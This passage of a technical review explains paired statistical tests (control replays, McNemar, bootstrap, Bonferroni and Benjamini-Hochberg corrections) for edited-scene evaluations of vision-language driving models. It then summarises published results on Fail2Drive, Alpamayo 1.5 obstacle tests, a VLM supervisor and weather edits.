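4. Run the unedited version again as a control replay.
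5. Compare the results scene by scene.
6. Retest any failures found by a search, using new seeds and new scenes.

A control replay measures how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The tester runs the unedited scenes a second time and analyses those runs as if they were the edited set. If the result changes in 12 of 40 scenes with the vest and in 11 of 40 in the control replay, the tester has little reason to attribute the change in any particular scene to the vest.

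The number of scenes whose result changes is more informative here than the average difference. If every scene fails 30% of the time at random, a control replay with one run per version will change the result in about 17 of 40 scenes. Around half of those will get worse and half will get better, so the average difference will be close to zero despite the noise.

The choice of seeds for the control replay also affects the noise estimate. Replaying the unedited scene with its original seeds in a perfectly repeatable simulator would give the same result every time, so the noise would appear to be zero. But in the edited runs, the traffic stops matching the original once the car acts differently, which adds noise that this replay would miss. A second control replay with new seeds gives a better estimate of that noise.

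A control replay doesn't show whether the editing software itself affected the car, which is what a placebo edit is for.

Measuring an edit's effect in a single scene takes many runs. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving VLA with normal and altered images, running every closed-loop scenario 30 times to average out the randomness. If the failure rate is about 30%, the difference between versions still has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points after 30 runs of each. Thirty runs are enough to detect a large effect in one scene, but a small effect will only show up across many scenes.

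### Counting by scene

Suppose a tester runs 40 scenes once with the coat and once with the vest and gets these invented results:

| | Fails with vest | Passes with vest |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails with coat** | 10 | 2 |
| **Passes with coat** | 10 | 18 |

The car failed in 20 of 40 scenes (50%) with the vest and 12 of 40 (30%) with the coat, a difference of 20 percentage points.

The McNemar test is a standard way to check whether chance could explain a result like this. It ignores the 28 scenes where both versions had the same outcome, since they don't favour either version. In the other 12, the car failed only with the vest in ten scenes and only with the coat in two. If the vest had no effect, the car would be equally likely to fail with the vest or the coat in each of these 12 scenes.

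The exact version of the test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2. There are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 tosses. Of these, 1 has no heads, 12 have one and 66 have two, which makes 79. Doubling this to include splits that are just as uneven in the other direction gives:

p = 2 × 79 / 4,096 ≈ 0.039

A result this uneven would therefore happen by chance about 4% of the time, which is just under the usual 5% threshold.

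An unpaired z-test would treat the 80 rollouts as coming from 80 unrelated scenes. The overall failure rate is 32/80 = 0.4, so the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.110. The difference of 0.2 is 1.83 standard errors, which gives p ≈ 0.068. This test is weaker than a paired test because it counts differences in scene difficulty as noise, even though the edited and unedited versions use the same scenes.

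Pairing helps only if the two versions of a scene tend to have the same outcome. If the failure rates were the same but the outcomes were independent, we would expect 6 scenes to fail with both the vest and the coat, 14 only with the vest, 6 only with the coat, and 14 with neither. The difference would still be 20 points, but the McNemar test would give p ≈ 0.115. If the seeds, traffic and starting positions don't match well, the tester loses most of the benefit of pairing.

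Even when the p-value is low, some of the ten failures that happened only with the vest may be noise. The two failures that happened only with the coat are presumably noise, and noise probably caused a similar number of the vest-only failures. The best estimate is that the vest caused about eight extra failures, but a single run of each version cannot show which eight. To find out, the tester has to rerun both versions of those ten scenes several times.

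Repeated runs do not count as extra scenes in the McNemar test. If the tester ran every scene five times and got the same result each time, counting every run would change the split to 50 to 10 and bring p below one in a million. The repeats would show that the results are repeatable, but the tester would still have tested only 40 scenes. It is better to calculate the difference in failure rate between the edited and unedited versions of each scene, then analyse those 40 differences.

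### How large the effect could be

A p-value doesn't say how large an effect is. A bootstrap interval does, by estimating how much the result might have changed with a different selection of scenes. In the invented example, the procedure is:

1. Draw 40 scenes at random from the original 40, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs from a scene together, with and without the vest.
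3. Calculate the difference in failure rates for the scenes drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This gives an interval of about 5 to 35 percentage points around the estimate of 20. The vest probably makes the car drive worse, but the effect could be minor or very serious.

If several scenes come from the same street, the tester should use a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole streets instead of individual scenes. Ten scenes at one crossing have the same buildings, lighting and road layout, so they provide less evidence than ten scenes in different places.

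The meaning of a bootstrap interval depends on what is resampled. Bulat and colleagues resampled the runs within each version of a scene, so their intervals show how much noise affected the results for the scenes they tested, but not how the results would change on other streets.

The tester also has to decide whether to spend a limited number of rollouts on more scenes or more repeats. With n scenes and r runs of each version, the standard error of the average difference is roughly:

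√[(τ² + w/r) / n]

Here τ is the standard deviation of the vest's true effect across scenes, and w is the noise from single runs, calculated by adding p(1 − p) for the two versions of each scene and averaging over scenes. Suppose the average failure rate is 30% in both versions, τ is 20 points, and w is 0.38. Running 40 scenes five times each gives a standard error of 5.4 points. Running 200 scenes once each takes the same number of rollouts and gives 4.6 points.

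New scenes are therefore better for measuring the average effect, if the tester can get them cheaply, while repeats are better for showing that the vest causes a failure in a particular scene. A reasonable compromise is to run many scenes once and then repeat those where the result changed.

### A paired test of Alpamayo 1.5

Cercola and colleagues used a paired comparison to test whether Alpamayo 1.5 would stop for an obstacle. They placed a stationary car in reconstructed AlpaSim streets, 40 metres ahead in the test car's lane, and let the model drive towards it in closed loop. They also ran the same streets without the added car. Both rollouts were completed in 24 of the 27 candidate scenes.

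The added car raised the front-collision rate by 54.2 percentage points, from about one rollout in four to about four in five. The 95% interval was 33.3 to 75.0 points. Of the 18 scenes that the model drove without a front collision when the lane was clear, 13 ended in one with the car added. These figures imply the following table:

| | Collision with added car | No collision with added car |
|---|---|---|
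| **Collision without it** | 6 | 0 |
| **No collision without it** | 13 | 5 |

The result changed in 13 scenes and got worse in all of them. The exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.0002 for a split of 13 to 0. Even if all three incomplete scenes had gone the other way, the split would have been 13 to 3 and p would have been about 0.02. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the overall increase, although with one rollout per version it could still account for one or two of the 13 collisions.

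The researchers also replayed the unedited scenes as a control. The replay showed no comparable change, and its 95% interval included zero. They conclude that sampling noise cannot explain the increase. The 13-to-0 split is stronger evidence for this than the interval is, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out and leave an average near zero. A count of the scenes that changed in the control replay would have been more useful than the interval.

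The model had enough room to stop. When it made the relevant plans, the obstacle was 8 to 24 metres away, and stopping would have required braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², well below the dry-road limit of about 8 m/s².

The model might still have reacted badly because the added car looked unnatural. Cercola and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a car that was already driving ahead of the test car in the recording. In one version this lead car drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a point along its recorded path. The test car hit the lead car in none of the 38 scenes when the lead car drove on, and in 42.1% of them when it stopped. In the 24 scenes where the test car had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the version where the lead car drove on, but still hit the stopped car in 13.

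Both tests have the same figure and interval because 13 of 24 is also 54.2%, but they use different scenes. The researchers picked the 24 scenes in the second test mainly by checking whether the path from the version without a stop would have hit the stopped car. This is a fair way to choose a subgroup, whereas choosing scenes where the car did badly after the stop would have guaranteed a high collision rate.

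They ran more paired tests to look for the cause. In CARLA, they compared scenes that were identical except for an obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, this time in open loop. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples, even though a simple classifier could almost always determine from the model's internal image data whether the obstacle was there. In recorded drives, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras.

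The model's written reasoning had little effect on its speed. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways 8 metres ahead, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. When they then steered the path generation directly, using the obstacle's exact position, collisions in the 24 scenes that required braking fell from 13 to zero. The model could therefore produce a safe path, but visual input did not influence its speed enough.

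The 58.1% figure has a 95% interval of 56.1% to 60.5%, which is probably too narrow. The figure is based on 144 obstacle scenes from only six places, and a clustered bootstrap tends to underestimate uncertainty when there are so few groups. At six new places, the figure was 65.0%, well outside that interval. The new places also looked different, so part of the gap may be a real effect of appearance.

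These results are good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 can fail to stop for an obstacle in simulation, but they don't show how it responds to a pedestrian's clothing. The first test added a car to a clear lane, and the second stopped a moving car. Both changed what the model should do, whereas putting a vest on a pedestrian usually doesn't.

A clothing effect would probably also be smaller, and 24 scenes might not be enough to detect it. With one run per version, at least six scenes must change, all in the same direction, for the McNemar test to give a p-value below 0.05. Six of 24 scenes is 25 percentage points, so a smaller difference could never reach that threshold.

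### Original and edited traffic

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison by changing how another road user moves. Signal temporal logic is a formal way to write requirements about events over time, such as "the other vehicle enters the lane within three seconds, and the gap is then too short". A language model turns a description of a dangerous situation into such a requirement. Other software then looks for a small change to the original scene that meets the requirement. Separate checks confirm that the test car could still avoid a crash.

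The researchers ran the learned planners Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, along with a reactive planner as a reference, on 200 of these edited scenes and on the originals. The paper calls each original scene a "seed" (not a random seed). Half of the scenes came from nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, and half from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios. A planner failed if it caused a collision or left the drivable area.

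| Scenes | Planner | Edited | Original | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 6% | 0% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 17% | 2% | 15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 13% | 3% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 18% | 4% | 15 (5 to 25) |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 8% | 1% | 7 (2 to 12) |

Zeng and colleagues ran the learned planners four times on each scene, averaged those results, and then averaged across scenes. Their bootstrap resampled related scenes as a group. These steps avoid counting repeats as new evidence. Failure rates on the original scenes were very low, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. Almost all the new failures were collisions with the vehicle or person whose movement the researchers had changed, and none of the original failures involved that road user, so the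 edits appear to have caused the new failures.

The results for individual types of scene are much less certain. On nuScenes, Diffusion Planner's failure rate rose by 50 percentage points in scenes where the two vehicles' paths crossed during a turn, but there were only four such scenes and the interval was 0 to 100. In the 11 scenes with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing, it rose by 20 points, with an interval of −2 to 57. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so these results are better treated as suggestions for further tests.

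As in the obstacle tests, the edits made driving harder and changed what the car had to do. The planners also worked from the positions and movements of other road users, without a vision-language model. The study is a useful example of how to compare edited and original scenes, but it provides no evidence about clothing.

### Testing many edits

Each garment a tester tries is another chance to be misled by noise. If 20 garments have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The lowest of the 20 p-values will average about 0.048. The vest's p-value of 0.039 is therefore moderate evidence of an effect if the vest was the only garment tested, but very weak evidence if it had the lowest p-value of 20 garments.

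The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it requires a lot of data. With one run of each version, a garment's effect would meet this threshold only if at least ten scenes changed, all in the same direction.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the garments that the tester reports, and it allows a few false alarms in exchange for finding more real effects. The tester sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The tester then finds the last p-value that is below its threshold and reports that garment along with all those before it. In this invented example, the other 15 p-values are all too high to matter:

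| Garment | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective trousers | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Bear costume | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Rain cape | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Hi-vis vest | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| White coat | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

The first two garments are significant under Bonferroni, and the first four are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for deciding what to test next, while Bonferroni is better if a single false alarm would have serious consequences, such as the developer having to retrain the model.

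Neither correction works well on the raw results of a guided search. The search picks each new edit based on earlier results, so it is hard to say how many tests took place or what results chance alone would have produced. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that inconsistent simulations are common and can change the results of randomised searches.

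Selection also makes real effects look larger than they are. Suppose a garment raises the failure rate from 10% to 50%, and the tester keeps only edits with at least four failures in five runs. Garments like this one that pass will have measured failure rates of 80% or 100%, averaging 83%. On a retest, the rate will fall back towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop when they replayed their attacks on robot arms.

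The same problem can affect a comparison between models. Zeng and colleagues retrained Diffusion Planner on their edited scenes and compared it with a version given more training on ordinary data. The planner retrained on edited scenes failed in 34.0% of dangerous scenes, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary version. But the researchers chose those test scenes partly because the ordinary version, or the original planner, failed or came close to the other vehicle in them. They acknowledge that this puts the ordinary version at a disadvantage, so some of the small improvement may come from the choice of scenes.

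The remedy is to retest the selected edits with data that wasn't used to select them. Suppose a search tries 300 edits that have no effect, in scenes where the car fails 30% of the time. The four-in-five rule will pick out about five of them. If the tester applies the same rule to those five with new seeds, the chance that any of them passes again is about 8%. An edit with a real effect may also fail such a strict retest, so it is better to use more runs the second time, perhaps 20 of each version.

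Rerunning the same scene with new seeds tests whether the failure there was real, while trying the garment in new scenes tests whether it also causes failures elsewhere. For the new scenes, the tester can choose the four garments with the strongest results, fix the number of scenes in advance, and correct for four tests instead of 300, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. If the vest keeps causing failures at the original crossing but has no effect on other streets, the failures probably depend on both the vest and something at that crossing, such as the light or the background behind the pedestrian.

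## What published tests have found

No published study appears to give a failure rate for vision-language driving models when people in the scene wear hi-vis vests or costumes. *HorizonWeaver* includes editing instructions that change a pedestrian's clothes, so it could be used for such a test. Researchers have mostly tested other edits, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal, putting an obstacle in the lane or adding rain.

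How much these tests reveal about clothing depends on what they changed. If a car brakes for a pedestrian but not for an animal in the same place, appearance is a likely cause. If it hits an obstacle added to a previously clear road, the obstacle's appearance may have played no part in the crash. Weather changes affect the whole scene, so they reveal little about the effect of one person's clothes.

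### Fail2Drive's 100 pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* is the most useful test to start with because it is closed-loop, pairs every altered route with a normal one, and includes two VLAs, SimLingo and Orion. The routes average only 219 metres and each tests a single situation, so the cause of a failure is fairly easy to see. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned driving systems on all 200 routes with three seeds.

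There are 17 kinds of alteration, and none of them changes anyone's clothes. In eight, the car has the same task on both routes but the important object looks different or stands differently. These are the closest to a clothing test:

- an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian;
- something partly covers a stop sign;
- the car ahead brakes without brake lights;
- an ordinary car, not an emergency vehicle, takes the test car's right of way;
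- a pedestrian steps out from behind an unfamiliar object;
- a parked car stands at an odd angle;
- a construction site has missing or different parts;
- an unfamiliar object blocks the lane.

The other nine add something to the scene, such as a wall across the road or a crowd on the pavement. In most of these, that spot is empty on the normal route.

The main measure is the success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without breaking a rule. There is also a driving score, which gives partial credit. The researchers combine the two using their harmonic mean:

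combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

The reported changes are relative. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on efficient VLAs that uses the same routes, gives the formula as 100 × (altered − normal) / normal. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24.3 percentage points but a relative drop of 30.6%.

| System | Input | Success, normal | Success, altered | Relative change in success | Relative change in combined score |
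|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (VLA) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
| Orion (VLA) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |

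Lidar measures distances with laser light. On average, the seven systems lost 22.8% of their success rate.

A rough calculation shows which drops could be noise. If each route had been driven only once and matching the routes had removed no noise, the standard error of SimLingo's 24.3-point drop would be √(0.793 × 0.207/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or 6.4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Orion's 6-point drop would have a standard error of 7.1 points, so it could be mostly noise. The true uncertainty is probably lower, because there were three runs and the routes were matched, but calculating it would require the results for each route.

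Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that starting from a pretrained VLM does not necessarily help a driving system cope with unfamiliar situations. SimLingo's results support this. Among the camera and lidar systems, it had the highest combined score on the normal routes, but its score dropped the most on the unfamiliar ones. However, the systems also differ in their sensors and training, and two VLAs are too few to judge the approach.

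### Where the failures were

The average drop combines tasks with very different results. The table gives the relative change in the combined score for the two VLAs and the three other systems that drove well on the normal routes.

| Correct response | What changes | SimLingo | Orion | HiP-AD | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | The pedestrian, vehicle or sign looks different | −9.0% | −9.6% | −5.6% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
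| Steer around an obstacle | The obstacle looks or stands differently | −32.2% | +47.9% | −27.1% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
| Do something unusual, such as wait at a blocked road | A new hazard appears | −64.2% | −34.0% | −46.6% | −43.9% | −59.7% |
| Drive on | An irrelevant object appears | −5.9% | −8.4% | +4.1% | −2.2% | −13.7% |

Orion's 47.9% gain is a rise from only about 23 to 34 points. Relative changes can be misleading when a system does badly on the normal routes.

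The scenes where the car should slow down or stop are the best guide to how a model might handle changes in clothing, and the drops there were small. This is mildly encouraging, because a model that brakes for many kinds of animal may also brake for someone in a costume.

The systems made more mistakes with animals whose shape was less human. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to detect and respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. When HiP-AD did mistake an animal for a pedestrian, it tended to place the pedestrian at the animal's legs. A costume that hides the legs might therefore be worth testing before one that only changes the colour of someone's clothes. This is a guess, because neither system is a VLM and a person in an animal costume moves differently from the animal.

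SimLingo broke the stop-sign rule in 6% of the normal scenes and 33% of those with partly covered signs. It did stop, but too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction. This is much less serious than driving through the junction, but the infraction rate does not distinguish between the two.

Results for any one kind of alteration also come from very few scenes. With 100 pairs divided among 17 kinds, each kind has about six pairs, or 18 drives per version. The increase from 6% to 33% would then be a difference of about five drives.

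Some systems relied on familiar objects near a hazard. TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 at normal construction sites to zero when the main warning sign was missing. SimLingo's score fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when the cones were missing but the large warning sign remained.

When a construction site was in the next lane, SimLingo slowed down and prepared to move left, but it usually stayed in its own lane. This makes it more plausible that a model could mistake a hi-vis vest for a sign of roadworks.

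### New hazards on a clear road

The worst results came from scenes with a hazard that had rarely or never appeared in the systems' training. When a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of drives. It did slow down, but its written explanation often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

This is a serious failure to handle pedestrians, but it is weak evidence that their appearance caused it. The normal version of the route has no pedestrians in the lane, so SimLingo might have hit them whatever they were wearing. The collision rate of 87% is also so high that a costume could hardly raise it further.

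All four of the stronger systems scored close to 100 on the clear road and zero when a wall blocked it. In one drive, SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road pictured on the wall. Poor vision cannot explain every failure of this kind, because PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, even though it had their exact positions.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a VLM can warn of a collision in similar scenes. The researchers drew SimLingo's planned path on the front camera image and asked two general-purpose VLMs whether it was safe. They counted a path as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision.

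Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths and gave false alarms for 0.3% of the safe ones. Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1% of the unsafe paths and gave false alarms for 1.9% of the safe ones. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each VLM's internal activity and adjusted the threshold for raising an alarm. This raised detection to 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 88.4% for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, but it also raised their false alarm rates to 51.8% and 44.5%.

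The test covered 15,321 images, but the whole dataset came from only 30 underlying scenarios, so it provides much less independent evidence than 15,321 separate scenes would. It also had no pairs of edited and unedited images. The VLMs judged single images without controlling the car, and their detection rates may have been low partly because they had difficulty reading a path drawn on a picture.

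### Adding a supervisor to the driving system

Newer systems drive the *Fail2Drive* routes better, but most still succeed much less often when the scene changes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that BridgeDrive succeeded on 95.0% of normal routes and 75.0% of altered ones. TFv6 succeeded on 93.3% and 70.7%, respectively.

The paper's own contribution is a supervisor that checks a driving system's plans during the drive. It works as follows:

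1. A separate set of detectors looks for objects that the driving system may have missed, and a VLM helps to check what they find.
2. A rule-based program checks the planned path for collisions and other problems.
3. If none of the system's paths passes, a VLM chooses another action, such as braking, reversing or steering around the obstacle.
4. The program checks that action too, and tells the VLM what was wrong if it fails.

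The main tests used Claude Opus 5 as the VLM. They were closed-loop and ran each route three times, without retraining the driving systems.

| Driving system | Normal, alone | Altered, alone | Normal, with supervisor | Altered, with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 95.3% | 85.3% |

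The supervisor helped most on the altered routes. For BridgeDrive, it cut the gap between normal and altered routes from 20 points to 10. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared, but in some cases the car avoided a collision and then got stuck behind an obstacle.

The improvement came only partly from the VLM. The supervisor also added lidar to UniAD and SparseDriveV2, which normally use only cameras, and it included detectors trained to find pedestrians and stationary obstacles. A separate comparison added one part at a time to SparseDriveV2 and averaged the results over normal and altered routes.

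| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With path checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With path checks and better detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With alternative actions as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with exact object information from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Checking the paths prevented most collisions but slightly reduced the success rate, because a car that stays stopped does not finish its route. A lower success rate therefore doesn't always mean more dangerous driving. Allowing the car to try another action raised the success rate again but led to some extra collisions.

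The last row suggests that faulty detection still caused many of the remaining failures. But PlanT 2.0 failed even with perfect information about objects, so a driving system must also respond correctly to what it detects.

The smaller Qwen3.5-9B reported nonexistent objects more often than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra did, and it interpreted the same scene inconsistently from one moment to the next. The two larger models sometimes misjudged movement but were better at correcting themselves when an action failed. The tests did not assess them as drivers, because another system did the normal driving.

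### Hazards added to recorded drives

Researchers have also added hazards to real camera images, which are closer to the models' training data than CARLA's images are. Theodoridis and colleagues set the distance to the hazard by travel time. They compare the path a model plans from the edited image with the path it plans from the original, where the hazard is not visible.

The table shows how often Alpamayo 1.5's planned path avoided the added object in one set of scenes.

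| Added object | 1 second ahead, original image | 1 second ahead, edited image | 2 seconds ahead, original image | 2 seconds ahead, edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 0.2% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 18.7% |
| Standing pedestrian | 0.2% | 4.3% | 11.1% | 31.4% |
| Stationary car | 0.0% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 37.1% |

The figures for the original images matter because a model can avoid an object by luck if it plans a different path from the human driver's. At two seconds, about half of Alpamayo 1.5's successes in avoiding crossing pedestrians were due to luck. Seeing the pedestrian helped in only another 9.5% of cases.

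The model responded better to a stationary car, perhaps because a car is larger and the model did not have to predict where it would be in two seconds. These results broadly agree with other tests of missed hazards, including the one in which Yang and colleagues found real avoidance in only 1.9% of cases. Both this test and theirs were open-loop.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested models' explanations as well as their paths. They took 66 scenes recorded in Germany and used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's VLM, to add hazards such as fires, vehicles on the wrong side of the road and falling cyclists. Each hazard had to follow believably from the previous two seconds and require a good driver to change course or speed.

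No human had driven the edited scenes, so there was no recorded path to use as the right answer. Instead, Gemini judged whether the model's explanation and path each addressed the hazard properly, and whether the path did so because of what the model had identified in its explanation.

The researchers compared Alpamayo 1.5 with three versions of their own planner. They rewarded one version for consistent explanations as well as accurate paths, using Pinocchio, a smaller VLM, to check whether each step of an explanation fits the image, the previous step and the final path.

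| Model | Explanation responded | Path responded | Both, with a causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained to match expert explanations | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained for accuracy and consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best planner changed its path properly in less than a third of scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield and then steered without slowing down. The planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

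Foutter and colleagues describe the consistent planner as 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5, based on the last column, but that ratio comes from about five successes against three. If the consistent planner's explanations and paths responded independently of each other, both would still respond in about four of the 66 scenes by chance. The test is therefore too small to show that better explanations led to better paths.

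Another weakness is that Gemini made the edits, judged the results and provided the labels used to train Pinocchio, so the consistent planner may have learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. In an earlier check, Gemini agreed with most human reviewers on 87% to 95% of examples, but that check tested judgments of whether explanations were consistent, not whether a model had responded to a painted hazard.

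The main results also don't include a response rate for the original scenes, so a planner that was already slowing down for a junction could get credit for responding to a fire. Running the original images and a placebo edit through the same judge would have helped to rule this out. The researchers treat the results as a rough indication, partly because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

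### Changes in the weather

For the weather test in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, the researchers made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 photographs of clear scenes. Six open VLMs then answered yes-or-no questions from a driver's point of view, such as whether to turn on the headlights. The models did not plan a path or control a car, so this was neither an open-loop nor a closed-loop driving test.

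The study's scene-change measure is the percentage of image pairs in which the model's answer changes between the original and the edited version. The other columns show accuracy on a wider set of weather images.

| Model | Accuracy when the answer is yes | Accuracy when the answer is no | Answers changed by weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 76.0% | 46.5% | 13.4% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 67.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% |
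| SmolVLM 2.2B | 43.8% | 85.8% | 28.1% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 74.5% | 81.5% | 32.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 85.8% | 67.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.8% | 79.0% | 34.2% |

On average, the models kept the same answer about 71% of the time. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely word every time, so random sampling cannot explain the changed answers.

It is harder to say whether 71% is bad. Rain should change the answer to a question about headlights, but not to a question about whether there is a pedestrian on the road. The measure also counts a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right. A model that answered by tossing a coin would change half its answers and appear more sensitive than any of the six. A more useful measure would include only questions whose right answer changes, and check whether the model gets both versions right.

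The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that some models use the image too little. Moondream tends to answer yes and SmolVLM tends to answer no. Moondream was right on 80.2% of questions about night scenes but only 36.6% of those about clear days, probably because yes is usually the right answer to questions about precautions such as headlights at night. A model that tends to answer yes could seem careful in a test that contained only hazards.

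The wording of the questions also had a large effect. When the researchers phrased them negatively, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4%. Guessing would give about 50%. A clothing test that relies on questions should therefore word each one in several ways, or it may measure the effect of the wording more than the effect of the vest.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, provide more direct evidence that appearance can affect driving plans. They changed the weather, lighting and general look of scenes while keeping the layout almost the same, and several types of planner performed significantly worse. Performance stayed steady when the planners got their visual input through DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. But these edits change the whole image, so a planner that performs poorly on them might still perform well when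 the only change is one person in unusual clothes.

### The main results side by side

The table includes two results from earlier experiments on missed hazards, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Cercola and colleagues. Each row compares a scene with and without the edit unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Design | Models | Edit | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | Closed-loop, CARLA | SimLingo, Orion and five others | Unfamiliar objects and situations | SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0% | No clothing edits, and many normal routes have no hazard |
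| *AutoAgent0* | Closed-loop, CARLA | Three driving systems with a VLM supervisor | Same routes | BridgeDrive's drop in success shrank from 20 to 10 points | Extra detectors contributed to the gains |
| Cercola and colleagues | Closed-loop, AlpaSim | Alpamayo 1.5 | Stationary car added | Front-collision rate rose by 54.2 points | Tests a new hazard, not appearance |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Open-loop, recorded drives | Alpamayo 1.5 | Crossing pedestrian added 2 seconds ahead | Avoidance rose from 9.2% to 18.7% | No credit for braking later |
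| Yang and colleagues | Open-loop, recorded drives | Three VLAs and three planners | Pedestrian removed | Real avoidance in 1.9% of relevant cases | No credit for braking later |
| Foutter and colleagues | Open-loop, recorded drives | Alpamayo 1.5 and three other planners | Hazard painted in | Path responded in 15.4% to 31.8% of edited scenes, with no rate for the originals | Gemini made the edits and judged the results |
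| *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* | Questions about still images | Six open VLMs | Fog, rain or snow added | 13.4% to 39.3% of answers changed | Counts right and wrong changes alike |

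## Explaining a failure and confirming it outside the simulator

A paired comparison can show that a costume makes a car hit pedestrians more often, but not why. The driving model may have missed the person, mistaken them for something else, or recognised them and driven on anyway. These failures need different fixes, even though the collision looks the same. For example, better image processing won't help a model that already recognises the pedestrian and still fails to brake.

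### Reading a model's internal data

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceptual failures from cognitive failures. In a perceptual failure, the information a VLM needs does not reach its last layer in a form a simple classifier can read. In a cognitive failure, the information is there, but the VLM still gives the wrong answer.

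The simple classifier is a linear probe. Each layer of a VLM turns an image into a long list of numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and training on labelled images sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score might mean "pedestrian" and a negative one "no pedestrian". Training does not change the VLM. Because the probe computes just a weighted sum plus a constant, it succeeds only if the VLM's activations already separate the two kinds of image.

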